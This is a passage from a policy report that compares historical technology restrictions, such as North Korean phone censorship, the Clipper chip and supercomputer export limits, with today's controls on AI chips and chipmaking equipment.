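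When a file arrives from a memory card or another phone, the software checks whether it is a permitted type and then whether it has a valid signature. If either check fails, the software deletes the file. The early version worked only inside certain apps, so people could get around it by opening files in the web browser. Later phones prevent this by running the check deeper in the operating system. On at least one tablet, apps also had to be on an approved list that ordinary users could not change, as the security researcher Florian Grunow explained in 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017).

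The phones also run a program called Trace Viewer, which takes screenshots that the owner cannot delete. According to Fortune (2025), a phone smuggled out in late 2024 and examined by the BBC took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where only officials could open it. The phone also replaced popular South Korean words with approved ones as the user typed.

In the deterrence formula, the signature check removes the benefit of copying a foreign film to a phone. The screenshots make street inspections more productive, because an officer can see what someone watched last week. Officers still do much of the inspection by hand. ASIAPRESS's *Surveillance and Control of Mobile Phones Intensifies* (2025) reported that patrols were stopping people to check their messages and photographs, and that specialists could recover deleted data from confiscated phones.

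North Koreans who had used the phones confirmed that the update effectively stopped them from watching or sharing unapproved files on the devices, according to 38 North's *The Regime Strikes Back* (2017). This is the best evidence that the system worked, though it comes from people who had left the country or were in contact with outsiders.

Some users found ways round it. Williams and Schiess interviewed two escapees who had connected phones to a laptop and installed Chinese software that gave them full control. One thought that less than 10% of people might have tried this, and the other estimated that 30% of the university students he knew had. Some wanted foreign films, but others wanted a photo filter or a game, or to wipe the screenshots so that a used phone would look newer and sell for more. The method did not work on models released after about 2017, and Williams and Schiess could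 not get into the memory of a 2019 phone through its USB port. A 2020 law punished installing a "phone manipulation program" with at least three months of labour.

They also found a weakness in the government's own Windows program for signing approved files, which contained the signing key. Anyone with a copy of the program could enter a phone's serial number and sign any film for that phone. The versions they tested were past their printed expiry dates, but their signatures still worked on devices made as late as 2019. The program made copying possible but slow, because each signature covered only the phones the user had listed.

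### Why the supplier's monopoly matters

North Korea could put its software on every legal phone because it controlled the supply. It doesn't make all of these phones. The 2019 phone that Williams and Schiess studied appears to be a model from the Chinese company Gionee, adapted for the North Korean market. But only domestic brands work on the network, and two state offices put inspection stickers on the tablets they approve, one for the software and the other for the radio hardware. Nat Kretchun, a co-author of a 2017 InterMedia study, said in KSL's *As North Koreans use phones, state finds new ways to censor* that the authorities had "complete control over hardware and software", and that essentially no other country did.

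Buyers also needed permission. One escapee described filling in an application, getting stamps from the police and the security agency, and waiting about three months. He said shops diverted 70 or 80 of every 100 imported phones to brokers, who resold them in markets at a higher price. These resales weakened the registry, which might no longer show who owned a phone. They did not affect the file checks, because the software was already on every phone the brokers sold. In Iran, by contrast, a smuggled Starlink terminal arrives without any software the government controls.

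Control of supply also let the government change the software on phones already in use. Owners had bought these phones before the government had the signature system, but they depended on its network and updates, so officials could install the new software on phones they had never inspected. Checking the location of AI chips after sale would likewise depend on the maker's access to each chip.

The software replaces a great deal of inspection by hand because there are so many phones. 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) estimates that North Korea has 6 to 7 million mobile lines for about 26 million people. In a 2022 survey of 50 residents, reported in 38 North's *Twenty Years of Mobile Communications in North Korea* (2022), 41 said they owned a phone. Inspecting even 5% of the lines by hand each year would take at least 300,000 searches, whereas the software checks every file on every phone.

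North Korea still relies on many people for surveillance. Williams and Slavney (2024), in *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, cite estimates that as many as one in 20 North Koreans, or about 1.3 million people, belong to the surveillance system. Informers notice things that software on a phone cannot, such as more visitors than usual at a neighbour's house. But officers take bribes, and Williams and Slavney think the state values digital records partly because it can use them to watch its own security forces. Power cuts limit digital surveillance, since cameras and networks need electricity that many rural areas lack for months at a time.

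Remote checking of phones may be the next step. Williams and Schiess found no evidence that the state was using phone data for surveillance on a large scale. More recently, Daily NK examined an app whose first version needed no network access. A later version requests permission to exchange data over the domestic network and to start whenever the phone is turned on. Those permissions would allow officials to check a phone without stopping its owner, but they don't prove that officials do this.

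The monopoly doesn't cover the USB sticks and portable players that people can still use to watch films, and the state relies on fear to control them. The death penalty has reportedly been used for sharing foreign media, according to a UN human rights office report described in DW's *UN* (2025). In May 2026 a human rights group in Seoul reported a sharp rise in executions over foreign culture, religion and "superstition", according to DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026). Such severe penalties suggest that the authorities have not managed to remove these devices.

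Near the border, people also use smuggled Chinese phones that connect to masts in China and carry none of the North Korean software. The authorities can only jam these phones or track their signals, and *North Korea expands jamming, surveillance of Chinese cell phones* reports that they intensified both efforts. Amnesty International found that callers went into remote mountains and kept their conversations short. Relatives abroad who wanted to reach someone in North Korea without a Chinese phone usually paid a broker who owned one to set up the call.

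## Which features went with success

Control of supply clearly mattered in North Korea, where the state's phone software has no effect on Chinese handsets used in the hills because the state didn't supply them. But having a single supplier can't be the whole explanation for success, since the Clipper chip came from one licensed maker and still failed.

The table below compares fifteen restrictions across the six features. It leaves out the All-Channel Law, which made manufacturers add a function instead of withholding one.

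### Fifteen restrictions side by side

A unit cost is high if only organisations could normally pay it, and low if many households could. A restriction "held" if most of its targets went without the capability while the rule mattered, and "partly held" if a substantial share went without it. A question mark marks a doubtful rating.

| Case | Suppliers | Unit cost | In use | Detectability | Substitutability | Hold after sale | Outcome |
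|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type founders, 1637–41 | 4 | High? | 40–60 lawful presses | Medium | Medium | None | Unknown |
| Disc factories, 1990s–2000s | Hundreds | High | Thousands of lines | Medium | Low, then high | Weak | Mixed |
| Digital music recorders, from 1992 | Few? | Low | Unknown | High | High | None | Failed |
| Clipper, 1993–96 | 1 | Low? | Few | Low | High | Strong? | Failed |
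| Banknote detection | Few? | Low | Millions | High | Medium, little demand | None? | Partly held? |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021–22 | 1, plus an unrestricted rival | Low | Many | High, then low | High | Medium | Failed within about 15 months |
| Supercomputers, to the late 1980s | A handful | High | Few | High | Low | Strong | Held |
| Multiprocessor computers, 1990s | Few | Medium | Thousands | Medium | High? | Weak | Failed |
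| Dutch radios, 1943 | Few? | Low | 1.2 million | Low | Low | None | Partly held |
| Romanian typewriters, 1983 | Few? | Low? | Unknown | High if registered | Medium? | None | Unknown |
| CB radio licences, 1970s | Many | Low | About 6 million | Low | Low? | None | Failed |
| Satellite dishes in Iran | Many? | Low | Over 10 million? | High | Low? | None | Failed |
| Starlink in Iran | 1, beyond Iran's reach | Low? | About 50,000? | Medium | Low | None for Iran | Partly held? |
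| North Korean radios and discs | Many | Low | Unknown | Low | Low? | None | Failed |
| North Korean phones | 1 (the state) | Low? | 6–7 million | High | Medium | Strong | Held on the phones |

The supplier column counts the firms a state had to compel. The entry for multiprocessor computers is "few", even though the limits failed, because American companies still dominated that market in the 1990s. Banknote detection has a question mark because the number of software companies involved is secret, although two firms dominated colour copiers. The ratings for recorders and Dutch radios assume that a few large electronics companies made most of them. Romania's rating is based on the report that shops did not sell typewriters.

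Clipper's unit cost is hard to rate because the telephones were expensive, but free software already provided the restricted capability, encryption that the government could not read, for e-mail. The rating for type founders is also a guess, because the known price is for a founder's tools, whereas printers bought finished type. A university department could afford a small multiprocessor computer, but a household could not. North Korean phones count as cheap because most people in a small survey owned one. Smuggling adds an unknown amount to the price of a Starlink terminal.

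Detectability covers both finding a device and noticing its forbidden use, and one can be easy when the other is hard. Inspectors could locate an exported computer but seldom check its use, and CB radio offences were easier to hear than to trace. Satellite dishes are easy to see, but police must go out and trace a Starlink terminal's signal. Pirates ran some disc plants underground, and Dutch and North Korean listeners hid their radios. Recorders, banknote scanners and North Korean phones rate high on detectability because the device itself detects the violation. Clipper rates low because other encryption was lawful, so the police had no violation to look for.

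Substitutability is high where people could easily switch to an alternative, such as a home computer for copying music, free software for encryption, or AMD's cards for mining. Clusters replaced supercomputers for much military work but not all of it, so the rating for supercomputers is doubtful. A home counterfeiter could use an old scanner, and a North Korean can watch a film from a USB stick. Printers in 1637 still had their old type, and readers could buy foreign books. People who wanted foreign broadcasts, however, had few alternatives to a radio or a dish.

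Control over devices after they were sold was strongest where supercomputer makers sent engineers and where North Korea installed updates. The agencies that held Clipper's keys had comparable power in theory, but a modified device could evade it. Nvidia could change its drivers. SpaceX can switch off any terminal, but it has refused to do so for Iran.

### Pairs of similar cases

In both Clipper and banknote detection, officials designed the restriction and manufacturers built it in, though no law required them to. Clipper looks easier because it had one maker and few units, while banknote detection had to reach millions of machines from competing firms. But unlike banknote detection, Clipper took away something its customers were paying for. The six features miss this difference because substitutability measures how easily people can switch, not whether they have a reason to. The comparison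 is imperfect, because central banks gave their software away while Clipper made a telephone expensive.

In both North Korean cases, the same government imposed severe punishments, and many of the films were the same. Discs kept spreading despite home inspections, but the update largely stopped unapproved files on phones, whose supply and software the state controlled. The evidence for phones comes from testimony rather than statistics, and nobody has shown how many people gave up foreign films altogether.

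Iran also threatens harsh penalties, but it doesn't supply the Starlink terminals it bans. Comparing this case with North Korea's phones suggests that punishment works much better when the state also controls supply and the network. Iran was more effective where it had such control, through its domestic internet providers.

Easy detection achieved little on its own. Iran's police could find satellite dishes far more easily than North Korean officers could find discs, but most dish owners kept their dishes.

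American export controls on computers first succeeded and later failed, though the target countries and the main makers stayed largely the same. In between, powerful computers became cheaper, more numerous and easier to expand, and dealers began selling them. Having few suppliers is therefore not enough for controls to succeed. We can't tell which of these changes made the controls fail, because they happened together.

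Hong Kong and mainland China licensed the same kind of disc factory over roughly the same years. By 2004 the piracy rate was far lower in Hong Kong, a gap the technology can't explain. Hong Kong's customs officers pursued pirates, while some Chinese local governments had licensed them.

### What a restriction seems to need

The clearest requirement for success is that there is no easy alternative that many users want. Such an alternative existed in four of the cases with a clear outcome (recorders, Clipper, the mining limiter and multiprocessor computers), and all four restrictions failed. The five restrictions that at least partly held faced no such alternative. But the lack of one doesn't guarantee success, since the restrictions on satellite dishes in Iran and on CB radios failed without one.

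Once millions of units are in use, a restriction also seems to need a check that runs inside the device. North Korean phones and banknote scanners have one, while CB radios and satellite dishes did not. The Dutch radios are a partial exception, because they had no such check but most owners surrendered them under threat of severe punishment.

Having few suppliers helps because it makes such a check easier to install. Detectability helps when the state can act on what it finds. Neither was enough for a restriction to succeed when users could easily get around it.

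The more expensive a machine is, the fewer buyers it tends to have and the fewer firms can survive by making it. Makers of very expensive machines can also afford to send engineers after the sale. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* describes a similar link in copyright. Before computer networks, large-scale infringement required heavy investment in copying and distribution, so major infringers typically needed a business model. Networks allowed many people doing small favours for friends and strangers to copy on the same scale. In 1997 Congress responded by letting prosecutors charge wilful infringers who made no profit, but enforcement received no more money or priority, and the law did not return copying to its old level.

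Expensive equipment keeps the number of owners small only if its price is high relative to what it can earn. A disc-pressing line was expensive, but it was so productive that hundreds of firms still found one worth buying.

### Arms control and the problem of inspection

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two features to explain why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost per unit.

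When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need more information to catch cheating. When the technology is used widely across the military and the civilian economy, inspections are dangerous, because a visitor who checks a factory for armed drones may also learn about many other products. "Dual Use Deception" predicts that agreements will almost always fail in the "dead zone" where both problems occur together.

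Long-range rockets illustrate the argument. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

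The study examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and rated the support for its theory as strong in 23 periods, moderate in one and neutral in five. States reached no agreement on four of the five technologies in the dead zone. The exception was biological weapons, which are covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no verification protocol.

Their theory fits both periods of supercomputer control. A supercomputer could run weather forecasts or weapons calculations, so civilian use was hard to tell from military use, but the machines were rare enough for buyers to accept guards and monitoring. In the 1990s powerful computers spread into ordinary offices, which moved them towards the dead zone. Nuclear technology resembles the early supercomputers in their account. A peaceful programme is hard to tell from a military one, but inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about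 the rest of a country's forces.

The theory fits North Korean phones and banknote scanners less well. Both are common devices whose forbidden use looks much like permitted use, yet the restrictions at least partly held. This is probably because Vaynman and Volpe study rival states that fear each other's spies, while a government that watches its own citizens loses nothing by learning more about them. Banknote detection avoids the spying problem differently, because the machine blocks the copy itself and, according to the central banks, doesn't track what its owner does.

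Most of the table falls outside Vaynman and Volpe's study. They exclude components such as microprocessors, communication and cryptologic equipment, and the means of production, because states gain little from mutual restraint in these. They add that most of these exclusions would have supported their theory, since no international agreement limits them. CoCom's computer lists are at least a partial exception, although they bound only the sellers. Vaynman and Volpe predict that international limits on military AI will fail, because its purpose is hidden in code that states won't show one another. This prediction concerns AI systems and doesn't settle whether states can control the chips.

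### When a gatekeeper can enforce a rule

Controlling the makers is a form of gatekeeper liability, which Kraakman (1986) described in *Gatekeepers* as making private parties liable if they do not withhold cooperation from wrongdoers. He was thinking of lawyers, accountants and employers. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* quotes his four conditions, and each fits some of the cases.

| Kraakman's condition | A case that bears on it |
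|---|---|
| Penalties that the state can realistically impose don't deter serious misconduct. | CB users ignored fines that were small and rare. |
| Gatekeepers lack enough private reason to act on their own. | London's printers hunted for illegal schoolbooks, which cost them money, more readily than for seditious pamphlets. |
| Gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever else wrongdoers could buy. | Clipper failed here, because other encryption was available. |
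| The law can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. | A disc factory could check a title, but a maker of blank discs could not know what buyers would record. |

His third condition is the closest published match to the pattern in the table. It requires the gatekeeper to succeed "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers", which covers both whether wrongdoers want a substitute and how easily they can find one.

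Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by how closely they deal with the people they watch. A whistleblower reports misconduct, a bouncer turns away customers on simple grounds, and a chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can influence what the client does. The carpenters and smiths of 1637, who had to report orders for presses, were whistleblowers. A supercomputer maker whose engineers kept returning to the customer was a chaperone. When dealers took over the sales in the 1990s, the maker often never saw the customer and could at best act as a bouncer.

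The four conditions don't cover devices already sold, so they can't explain why a restriction on every new unit may take a decade to have much effect. They also describe a private gatekeeper whom the state must persuade through law, whereas in North Korea the state controls the supply itself.

Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argues that Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper is too narrow for the internet, where people's roles keep changing. A blogger, for example, is subject to the rules of the hosting company but decides which comments appear on the blog. The disc burner similarly turned the factory's customers into manufacturers. Laidlaw also objects that theories of gatekeeping address users' misconduct but neglect their rights. A count of who went without a capability has the same gap unless it includes the burden on lawful users.

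### Physical and non-physical assets

Vermeer bases his distinction between physical and non-physical assets partly on nuclear technology, his clearest example of success. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since been able to make or acquire them, but Vermeer counts only ten that have. States could watch for fissile material, test explosions and missiles, but they could not recover a secret once it leaked.

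The table supports him in cases where people could use the information without the restricted device. Copied songs kept circulating despite the recorder rule, and encryption worked without the Clipper chip. But every restriction in the table involved a physical object, from satellite dishes to supercomputers, and seven clearly failed. Physical devices are easier to control only if the state can reach enough of them and users can't get the same function elsewhere.

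Vermeer's account of encryption also describes cooperation between the government and researchers, which a table of device features leaves out. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on codes. It then discussed the problem openly with academics, who accepted a limited security review of their work. The agreement weakened as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and felt shut out of the decisions. Vermeer thinks the export rules very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users could still get it. He also links the old practice of allowing weaker encryption for export to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard for emergency services.

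In genetic engineering, scientists' consent mattered more than the equipment. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos, despite his country's rules and earlier warnings from other scientists. Officials could regulate the cells and laboratories used in both kinds of work. Vermeer notes that the earlier researchers were a small community who mostly discussed safety, while embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical questions they disagreed about.

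### How much fifteen cases can show

Six features that can each be high or low allow 64 combinations, so fifteen cases leave most of them empty. For example, the table has no cheap device that had few owners and no substitute, and whose maker kept full control while the government was uninterested. Without such cases, nobody can separate the effect of price from that of the number of owners or political will.

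Even the best pattern could be luck. Twelve cases have a reasonably clear outcome, once we set aside the founders, the typewriters and the disc factories. Seven of the twelve failed, including all four with an easy and popular substitute. If substitutes had no effect, the chance that those four would all fall among the failures is:

**7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 7%**

The table has six features to choose from, and if each had the same 7% chance of producing a pattern this neat, at least one would do so about 36% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the features overlap. The case for substitutability therefore rests more on the detailed histories, which show people switching to something else, than on the count.

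The failures aren't independent either. Home computers undermined both the recorder rule and the controls on disc factories, software that ran on them undermined Clipper, and clusters of their processors undermined the supercomputer limits. All this happened within about fifteen years, as computers rapidly became cheaper, so to some extent the table lists one event four times.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Historians and journalists write about restrictions that failed publicly or worked alarmingly well, and governments seldom attempt ones that look hopeless. Vaynman and Volpe reduced this problem by testing every arms control agreement within their scope. Their method still depends on their own judgement, because they rated both the technologies and the support for their theory.

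Anyone who rates a case after learning how it ended may also adjust the rating to fit the outcome. Some of the important ratings could have been made beforehand. Free encryption software was available before Clipper, and the 1995 export study forecast that computers beyond the reach of export controls would soon exceed the performance needed for its first group of military uses. The claim that few people wanted to get round banknote detection is weaker, because it rests partly on the fact that the arrangement lasted.

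Repression is the main rival explanation for North Korea's success, but it can't be sufficient. The same state failed to stop radios and discs, and Iran's penalties didn't eliminate satellite dishes. Fear seems to work best when officials can find offenders easily, as the phone software lets them do. The surrender of most Dutch radios suggests that fear can also work without easy detection, though for a shorter time.

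Political will explains the difference between Hong Kong and China better than any feature of the discs does, and it may explain why central banks have kept developing banknote detection for over two decades. It also depends partly on the other features, because governments lose interest in a rule that burdens many voters or a large industry. Pressure from computer makers, for example, helped loosen the American export limits.

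A restriction that kept working for years despite a cheap, popular substitute would be good evidence against the pattern. Hong Kong is the closest case, since its piracy rate fell while disc burners were spreading, but that rate leaves out copies that people burned or downloaded for themselves.

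## AI chips at the factory: few makers, high prices

Of the fifteen restrictions, the early export limits on supercomputers most resemble today's limits on AI chips. Like those supercomputers, AI chips are expensive and come from few makers. But the makers sell millions of AI chips a year, and companies in several countries have to cooperate to produce each one.

### From the designer to the lithography machine

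Epoch AI tracks five large designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), it estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, and Google's and Amazon's for most of the rest.

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the die with data. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the dies for all four American designers. This requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then joins the die and the memory on a thin silicon wiring layer, an advanced packaging method it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two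 parts.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia has over 60% of computing power |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | TSMC has 72.5% of the market for chips of all kinds |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity |
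| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One firm |

The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of the global foundry market at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These shares include simple chips for household electronics, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* finds that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre processes, which the leading AI chips use.

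Memory and packaging are especially useful points of control because they have few customers outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A rule on HBM would therefore affect far fewer companies unconnected with AI than a rule on advanced dies. Makers of blank discs and office processors could not tell harmful buyers from ordinary ones, but almost everyone who buys HBM is building AI chips. Advanced dies may also come to be used mainly for AI. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a forecast that AI will take about 86% of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometre process by 2027.

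### Yearly output and prices

The AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 had a combined computing power of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If the stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the makers added about 10 million H100-equivalents that year. If annual sales are still growing about 2.5-fold, the makers are adding roughly 25 million in 2026.

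The number of physical chips is probably smaller, because one new chip can count as several older ones. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 older chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

Prices depend heavily on the country. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar. When the buyer gets a whole server, the price per chip includes a share of the price of the server's other parts.

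| Product | Place and date | Price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | United States, April 2026 | About $550,000 | $69,000 |
| The same server | China, April 2026 | About $1 million | $125,000 |
| Server with eight older H200 chips | China, late October 2026 | Over $900,000 | Over $112,000 |
| H200 card without a server | Chinese university purchase, October 2026 | About $66,000 | $66,000 |

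The B300 prices come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), which attributes the Chinese premium to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. The H200 server price, about three times what it had been a year earlier, comes from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. CNA also reports that sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though buyers may have paid less. The university bought only two cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

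AI chips therefore rate high on unit cost, since few households could afford even one. But the price of a server doesn't keep the number of owners small. In the early 1990s, many universities and company departments could afford a $500,000 computer. Allowing for inflation, a $550,000 server costs only a little over half as much.

Developers of leading models typically need tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale the cost becomes prohibitive. Even 10,000 B300 chips would fill 1,250 servers and cost nearly $700 million, not counting the networks and the building. States therefore have far fewer potential buyers to watch if they want to stop the training of leading models than if they want to stop anyone from running a model.

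### The case for controlling AI through its chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that four properties make computing power easier for states to control than data, algorithms and talented people, which AI developers also need.

Computing power is *detectable* because large AI projects need large data centres. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm costs almost nothing to copy. Computing power is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and compare their speeds, while nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. The industry that makes the chips is *concentrated*, and new firms can't easily enter it or expand supply quickly.

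The earlier cases support the argument about concentration but suggest limits to the arguments about excludability and quantifiability. Whoever has a chip can exclude others from using it, so a seller loses that power on delivery unless it keeps some control over the chip after the sale. Quantifiability makes a rule easier to write but not necessarily easier to enforce. In the 1990s, limits based on Mtops ratings failed even though officials could calculate the rating of any computer.

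The four properties also leave out substitutability, the feature most clearly linked to failure in the earlier cases. The paper discusses it separately, among its reservations. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance, so controls on that level gradually weaken. The most advanced models may still need more computing power than before, so their developers would remain few and easier to regulate. New methods could also let developers split training between several smaller data centres, which are harder to find.

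Some dangerous uses may never need many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing power that GPT-4 did. With $200 and one graphics processor, researchers removed the safety features from Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The paper concludes that controls on chips can't reliably restrict such work, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the rules periodically.

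The paper also warns that the controls could do harm. Reports on how customers use computers could expose private or commercial information, remote shutdown switches could create security weaknesses, and a government could misuse its power over a resource that much of the economy needs. Its nineteen authors disagree about which controls, if any, would be desirable.

Manufacturing has become slightly more concentrated since the paper appeared in February 2024. The paper put the joint share of TSMC and Samsung at 74.3% of contract manufacturing, and TrendForce's latest figures add up to 78.4%. Nvidia's share of chip design appears to have fallen from over 90% to about 60%, but mostly because the two figures measure different markets. The paper's figure covers only data-centre graphics processors, which leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The paper also predicted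 that buyers would evade the controls and that excluded countries would build their own supply chains, and both have happened.

### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's newest AI chips, the Ascend 910B, and found that TSMC had made part of it. TSMC told the US Commerce Department that it had received a suspicious order for a chip resembling Huawei's, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. TSMC then stopped production for Sophgo, a Chinese firm suspected of ordering on Huawei's behalf. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported.

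Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had by then made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Sophgo bought about $500 million worth of wafers and passed on some 2.9 million dies, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That works out at only about $170 per die. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, uses two dies, so Huawei would have enough for 1 million to 1.45 million chips, depending on the estimate, if every die worked.

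This was a failure of enforcement, not a sign that advanced manufacturing had become too common to control. Huawei still had to go to TSMC, and reportedly did so through shell companies. TSMC was well placed to notice, since it had made the original Ascend 910 before the sanctions. A chip manufacturer can examine a design before it starts production, much as a disc factory can check a title against a customer's licence.

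The dies still needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which gave the exporting states another chance to limit Huawei's output. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production. Notebookcheck describes a later examination of the 910C that found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, although both companies said they had stopped dealing with Huawei when the restrictions began. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) named HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. A company that evades controls on one component may therefore still be limited by controls on another.

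### Machines that China could still buy

The Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure, and has kept the ban since. Chinese manufacturers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. By exposing each wafer several times, they can still make advanced chips, including Huawei's, though at a higher cost and with more defects. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that these manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are probably running in Chinese factories.

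Governments also gave buyers time to stock up. In mid-2023 the Netherlands announced a ban on ASML's more advanced DUV machines, the 2000 series, but let the company ship them until January 2024. China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales of lithography machines in the third quarter of 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine*. Chinese firms were also building factories for older types of chip, so the rush to beat the deadline explains only part of these sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026, although that figure also includes servicing.

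Rules that cover only factories making advanced chips leave another gap, because a company can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it. American lawmakers made this argument for the MATCH Act, a bill they introduced in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill would ban exports of the more advanced DUV machines to anywhere in China. It would also cover every factory belonging to five named companies, including Huawei and SMIC, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains.

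Servicing gives supplier states strong leverage over machines already sold. Like the early supercomputers, lithography machines depend on the maker's engineers, spare parts and software updates. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The MATCH Act would require licences for this work, which officials would normally refuse. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese firms might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them. A state that withdraws servicing may lose its leverage permanently if the owners learn to maintain the machines themselves.

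The supplier states chose to leave most of these gaps open. They knew about the DUV machines and the service contracts, and ASML could have stopped both without locating any devices in China.

### Chips that Washington sold and Beijing refused

The United States has also changed which chips it restricts. After the US government limited exports in 2022, Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The US government reversed that decision in August, but the Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* (2026) reports that production stopped later that month.

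In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Officials pointed out that the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, said the government also hoped to take customers from Huawei (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*).

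The Commerce Department put the policy into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chinese customers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing.

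| Date in 2026 | Decision or report | Number of H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| January | Beijing lets ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy | More than 400,000 in total |
| May | Washington has cleared ten Chinese firms | Up to 75,000 each |
| July | Beijing reportedly plans to approve fewer | Possibly under 200,000 in total |
| November | Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| November | Chips received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

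Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) gives the January figure, and CNA gives the July and November figures. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might have hidden weaknesses.

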